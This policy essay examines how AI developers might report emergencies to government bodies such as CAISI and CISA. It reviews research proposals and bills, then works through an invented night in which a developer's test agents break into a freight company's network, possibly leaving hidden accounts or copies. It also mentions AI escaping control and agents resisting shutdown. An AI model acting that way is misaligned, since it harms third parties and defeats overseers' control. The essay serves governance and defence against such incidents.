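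In their worked example, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which sends the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses before an adversary builds a similar one. The example gives no times for the first steps, and nothing has gone wrong when the developer reports. The design therefore suits an evaluator's dangerous finding better than a break-in under way.

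Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers share more information with more people. Only governments would learn how a company builds its models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all learn about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses and stolen model weights. A developer would see its competitors' reports only if it contributed its own. The paper leaves open when a company should report, including how quickly it should send an urgent message.

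*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts more emphasis on speed. It works through three imagined emergencies: an AI system that escapes its developer's control, a theft of model weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. In the first, worried employees don't know which official to contact. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. The government could set up a new one or add specialists to existing lines at CISA, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Officials would also interview researchers at the leading developers regularly, perhaps monthly, so they might hear about a problem before anyone had formally tested for it.

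### Sorting the reports

A coordinator that received hundreds of reports a year would have to decide quickly which ones mattered. O'Brien and colleagues recommend categories like those CISA uses for software flaws, which include "track", "attend" and "act", so that the recipient knows from the label what to do. A working group for each type of danger would receive the relevant reports together. The health department would lead on biological weapons, for instance, and CISA on hacking. Reports of a threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council.

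No existing agency was an obvious choice to lead on the danger of an AI system acting on its own, so O'Brien and colleagues gave that job to the coordinator. The break-ins of 2026 were of this kind. A government that builds the rest of their system without the coordinator would therefore have nobody in charge of the cases that have already happened.

Wasil and colleagues describe two ways a warning can stall inside a government. A junior official may not know whom to tell, or may tell a senior official who lacks the background to see why it matters. Services Australia's "low" rating for the Medicare break-in resembles the second failure. Wasil and colleagues propose a written plan with agreed triggers, simple flowcharts, and contact details for officials, AI companies and the firms that supply computing power.

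The American government has started on parts of this. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to score the severity of incidents and near misses, but list severity scores as an area for future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities more clearly as work still to do.

### What the testing institute would do

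O'Brien and colleagues considered four government offices for the role of coordinator. One was US AISI, which had the technical knowledge and, because it was not a regulator, might worry companies less when they had to report to it. The others were CISA, which already shared cyber warnings with companies; the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then collecting information on advanced models; and an Energy Department office with access to classified laboratories. O'Brien and colleagues wanted US AISI to join every working group as a technical adviser, whichever office became coordinator.

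Kolt and colleagues name both the American and British institutes as possible recipients. They argue that a recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. The institutes' record of testing is good evidence of technical competence. Neither institute has the legal authority to respond, and the American institute's informal reporting line to the White House makes its independence harder to judge.

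### Bills in Congress

The main argument for putting the American institute into law is continuity. Representative Jay Obernolte argued early in 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to build a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, agreed that the institute should have a basis in law but wanted it to concentrate on standards. A law that followed his view would make the institute permanent but would not make it easier to reach at night.

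Two proposals would have given it that basis. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes the Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February. In June Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says the draft would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models, which could remove the reporting duties in California and New York.

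Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, which is far too long to wait after a break-in. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists stolen weights and attempts to resist shutdown among the reportable events and does not mention injury as a condition. A company could send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. CAISSI could receive the reports on the Secretary's behalf.

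Other bills would strengthen different agencies. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. Reviews would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would give the NSA a power that CAISSI lacks, and company engineers might come to know the NSA's reviewers better than they know CAISSI's evaluators.

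CISA could gain some of the expertise that its telephone line lacks. One bill in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would create a trial programme to bring in AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. Another bill, described in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*, dates from October and would give the agency a year to set up an AI task force. If some of those specialists took turns on call, CISA would have something close to the hotline that Wasil and colleagues wanted, though the summaries of the two bills don't mention on-call duty.

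### Would companies tell their testers less?

A company may show evaluators fewer of its weaknesses if the same people will later receive its accident reports. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to worry about trade secrets, their reputations, lawsuits and being the only company that reports. A duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing thoroughly.

Trade secrets are the easiest of these to protect. A company can describe what an agent did without describing how it trained the agent, and it can send its notice to a few named officials. If the institute needs to warn other developers, it can leave out the company's name. Kolt and colleagues suggest both measures but admit that competitors may sometimes guess who sent the notice.

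Lawsuits are a harder problem. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is what a prosecutor or plaintiff would want. Kolt and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a law that protects companies from liability arising from their reports. The ROOT CAUSE Act, one of the bills in Congress that ExecutiveGov describes, offers a limited model. It would set up a board at CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, and nobody would face liability on the basis of the board's findings.

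A testing agreement cannot create that kind of legal protection. The institute can promise not to volunteer a report to prosecutors, but it would still have to obey a court order. The objection is therefore strong when a company's own agents have broken into another network, and weak when the company is the victim of a theft. The institute could reduce the damage to testing by having a duty officer outside the test team take the calls and consult an evaluator only on technical questions, though the engineer might then be speaking to someone she has never met.

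### Can a small institute answer at night?

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator with 15 staff would cost about $8 million a year and could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The $8 million is four-fifths of CAISI's budget. A single desk, staffed day and night by five people, would cost about $2 million a year at their rate of $400,000 per employee.

Staffing is a reasonable objection to a new office but not to an on-call telephone, which would be much cheaper. If ten evaluators took week-long turns, each would carry the phone about five weeks a year. They would need extra pay and someone to call for help, but few emergencies would probably reach them. UK AISI, which is much larger, could share the work among more people. Alternatively, CISA's operations centre could answer the calls and wake an evaluator when needed, much as Wasil and colleagues suggest.

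### Does an institute without powers only add a step?

CAISSI cannot order a company to stop its agents, and the victim's staff can disconnect machines faster than any official. A company that called CAISSI first and waited for advice could make the damage worse, so it should call the victim and CAISSI at the same time. CAISSI would be useful mainly for what it can add within the next hour, such as a prediction of what the model is likely to do next and advice on which agency can help.

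CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of advanced models has already been useful outside testing, since the October incident practices draw on it, according to ExecutiveGov. A duty officer at CISA could read those practices, but would find it much harder to judge from them whether a particular model had likely left a hidden copy of itself on the victim's servers. In simple cases, such as a stolen password, the institute adds little and the company can reasonably go straight to CISA or the FBI.

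### What if the one contact fails?

A single phone number is easy to remember, but a storm, a cyberattack or a reorganisation could put it out of service. A number assigned to a role would keep working after another change of director at CAISI. New York's requirement for three contacts at each large developer is a sensible model, and the government could offer developers three contacts of its own. If nobody at CAISI answered within ten minutes, the call could pass automatically to CISA.

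O'Brien and colleagues also considered a coordinator outside the government, like the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long handled reports of software flaws. Such a coordinator could hire more easily and might survive a change of administration. It would probably be a good backup for technical advice, but it would have more difficulty reaching the intelligence agencies.

### What if the tester is involved?

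An institute's own test can go wrong, as UK AISI's did in July 2026. If a company and an institute are both responsible for such a test, neither is well placed to judge how serious the accident is, and both would prefer to resolve it quietly. The Federation of American Scientists has a similar worry about the NSA's double role in assessing covered models. It wants independent research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments.

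Outside assessors would be too slow for the first hour of an emergency, but the agreement could name a different recipient for emergency notices in advance. If CAISSI ran the test, the first notice could go to CISA, with a copy to CAISSI because its staff would still need to help stop the agents. The ROOT CAUSE board could investigate later if a majority of its members voted to.

Any such arrangement would leave out many dangerous AI systems, because their makers have no testing agreement. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites work at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Large AI companies would not have seen that attack through their own monitoring. The institutes would also need to take calls from victims, who would more likely call the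 police or CISA first.

### A hypothetical Saturday, under the agreements as publicly known

The following case is invented. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in January 2027, an engineer at an AI developer in San Francisco gets an alert that AI agents from an internal test have used a stolen password to enter the network of a freight company in Ohio. It is 5 a.m. in Washington and 10 a.m. in London. Nobody is hurt, and she has stopped the test by 2.20, but she doesn't know what the agents took or whether any of them left software behind.

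The developer has agreements with both institutes, but the agreements' published texts and announcements don't name anyone for her to call. If she has an evaluator's mobile number, she can try that. Otherwise she can call CISA or the FBI, but neither is likely to have anyone on duty who knows the model. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Super Intelligence Force calls disclosure a national security duty. By early December, however, the force had not announced a number for companies to call.

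The law is little help to her. She probably doesn't have to report to California or New York, since nobody is hurt, and the European code gives her until Thursday to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In its summary of the October practices, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions no deadline for voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA.

She therefore wakes her manager, who wakes a lawyer, who wants to know more before anyone outside the company hears about it. If the night goes well, somebody still calls the freight company before breakfast and reaches a guard at the front gate. In a worse but quite plausible case, the freight company hears on Monday, and the evaluators hear when one of them asks why the week's test has been cancelled. An unpublished clause, or an engineer who decides to call without permission, could improve the outcome.

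### The same night with a one-page addendum

Suppose that the developer and CAISSI had added six clauses to their agreement, drawn mostly from the proposals above:

- **Duty officers.** Each side keeps one person on call at all hours, with two backups, and exchanges a code so that either can check who is calling.
- **Trigger list.** The duty officer must call when agents enter an outside system, somebody steals model weights, a test reveals an immediate danger, or a government learns of a threat to the company. Near misses can wait until the next working day.
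- **A first notice with few facts.** The caller has 30 minutes from the first credible sign to say what happened, which model is involved, whether it is still running and who may be affected. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer.
- **Protection.** The recipient uses the notice only to limit harm, keeps it from competitors, and follows an agreed procedure if somebody requests it under freedom of information law.
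- **Forwarding rules.** The institute may immediately give CISA and the victim whatever they need to stop the damage. Details of how the company built the model stay with the institute.
- **Drills.** The two sides practise twice a year, once without warning and outside office hours.

The protection clause follows a type of contract that the Department of Homeland Security already uses, the Information Sharing and Access Agreement. O'Brien and colleagues explain that one side promises accurate information and the other limits how it will use that information. They also suggest giving known reporters an electronic signature so that the recipient can prioritize their messages. Here, the signature could replace the code.

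At 2.20 the engineer hands the matter to the company's duty officer. The trigger list includes agents in an outside system, so the officer can call CAISSI without a lawyer's permission. He calls at 2.30, gives the model's name, the freight company's name and the time the test stopped, and says everything else is unknown. A colleague is already trying to reach the freight company.

The evaluator on call tested an earlier version of the model, which tended to create spare user accounts when it broke into a simulated network, so she asks the company to look for them. At 2.50 she passes the freight company's name, the stolen password's origin and the possible spare accounts to CISA's operations centre, which can keep calling until it finds somebody at the freight company with access to the servers. By 3.30 the freight company's technicians have closed two accounts they would not otherwise have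 known about.

These times are invented, and a real incident would go less smoothly. The evaluator may never have seen a model like this one, especially if it is a research prototype, as at Hugging Face. The freight company may not answer anyone until eight. UK AISI should also be told if the same test could have reached British networks, but the forwarding rules would need to name it, and the White House might object. Even so, several people who could limit the damage would be working on the problem before sunrise in Ohio.

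The table shows how far each clause would meet the six requirements for a crisis channel.

| Clause | Requirements it helps to meet | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officers | 1, a person reachable at any hour; 4, a recipient who understands and believes the message | Guarantee that the evaluator on call knows the model |
| Trigger list | 2, a sender permitted or obliged to speak | Detect an incident, or penalise a company that stays silent if the addendum is not binding |
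| First notice with few facts | 2, because the sender need not wait for certainty | Prevent false alarms |
| Protection | 3, a recipient who can keep the message confidential; 2, because the sender has less to fear | Override a court order or stop a prosecution |
| Forwarding rules | 5, a recipient who can act or pass the message on | Give the institute power to order anyone to act |
| Drills | 6, a practised route; they also test whether 1 is true | Reproduce the fear of blame on a real night |

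The protection and forwarding clauses are in tension. Every extra agency that receives the notice can help, but it can also leak the notice or use it against the company. If CISA passes it to the FBI, the Justice Department's task force may soon have it too. The addendum could require each recipient to accept the same limits before it receives anything beyond the victim's name and the means of entry. The parties would have to arrange this with CISA and the FBI beforehand, because there will be no time to negotiate during an emergency.
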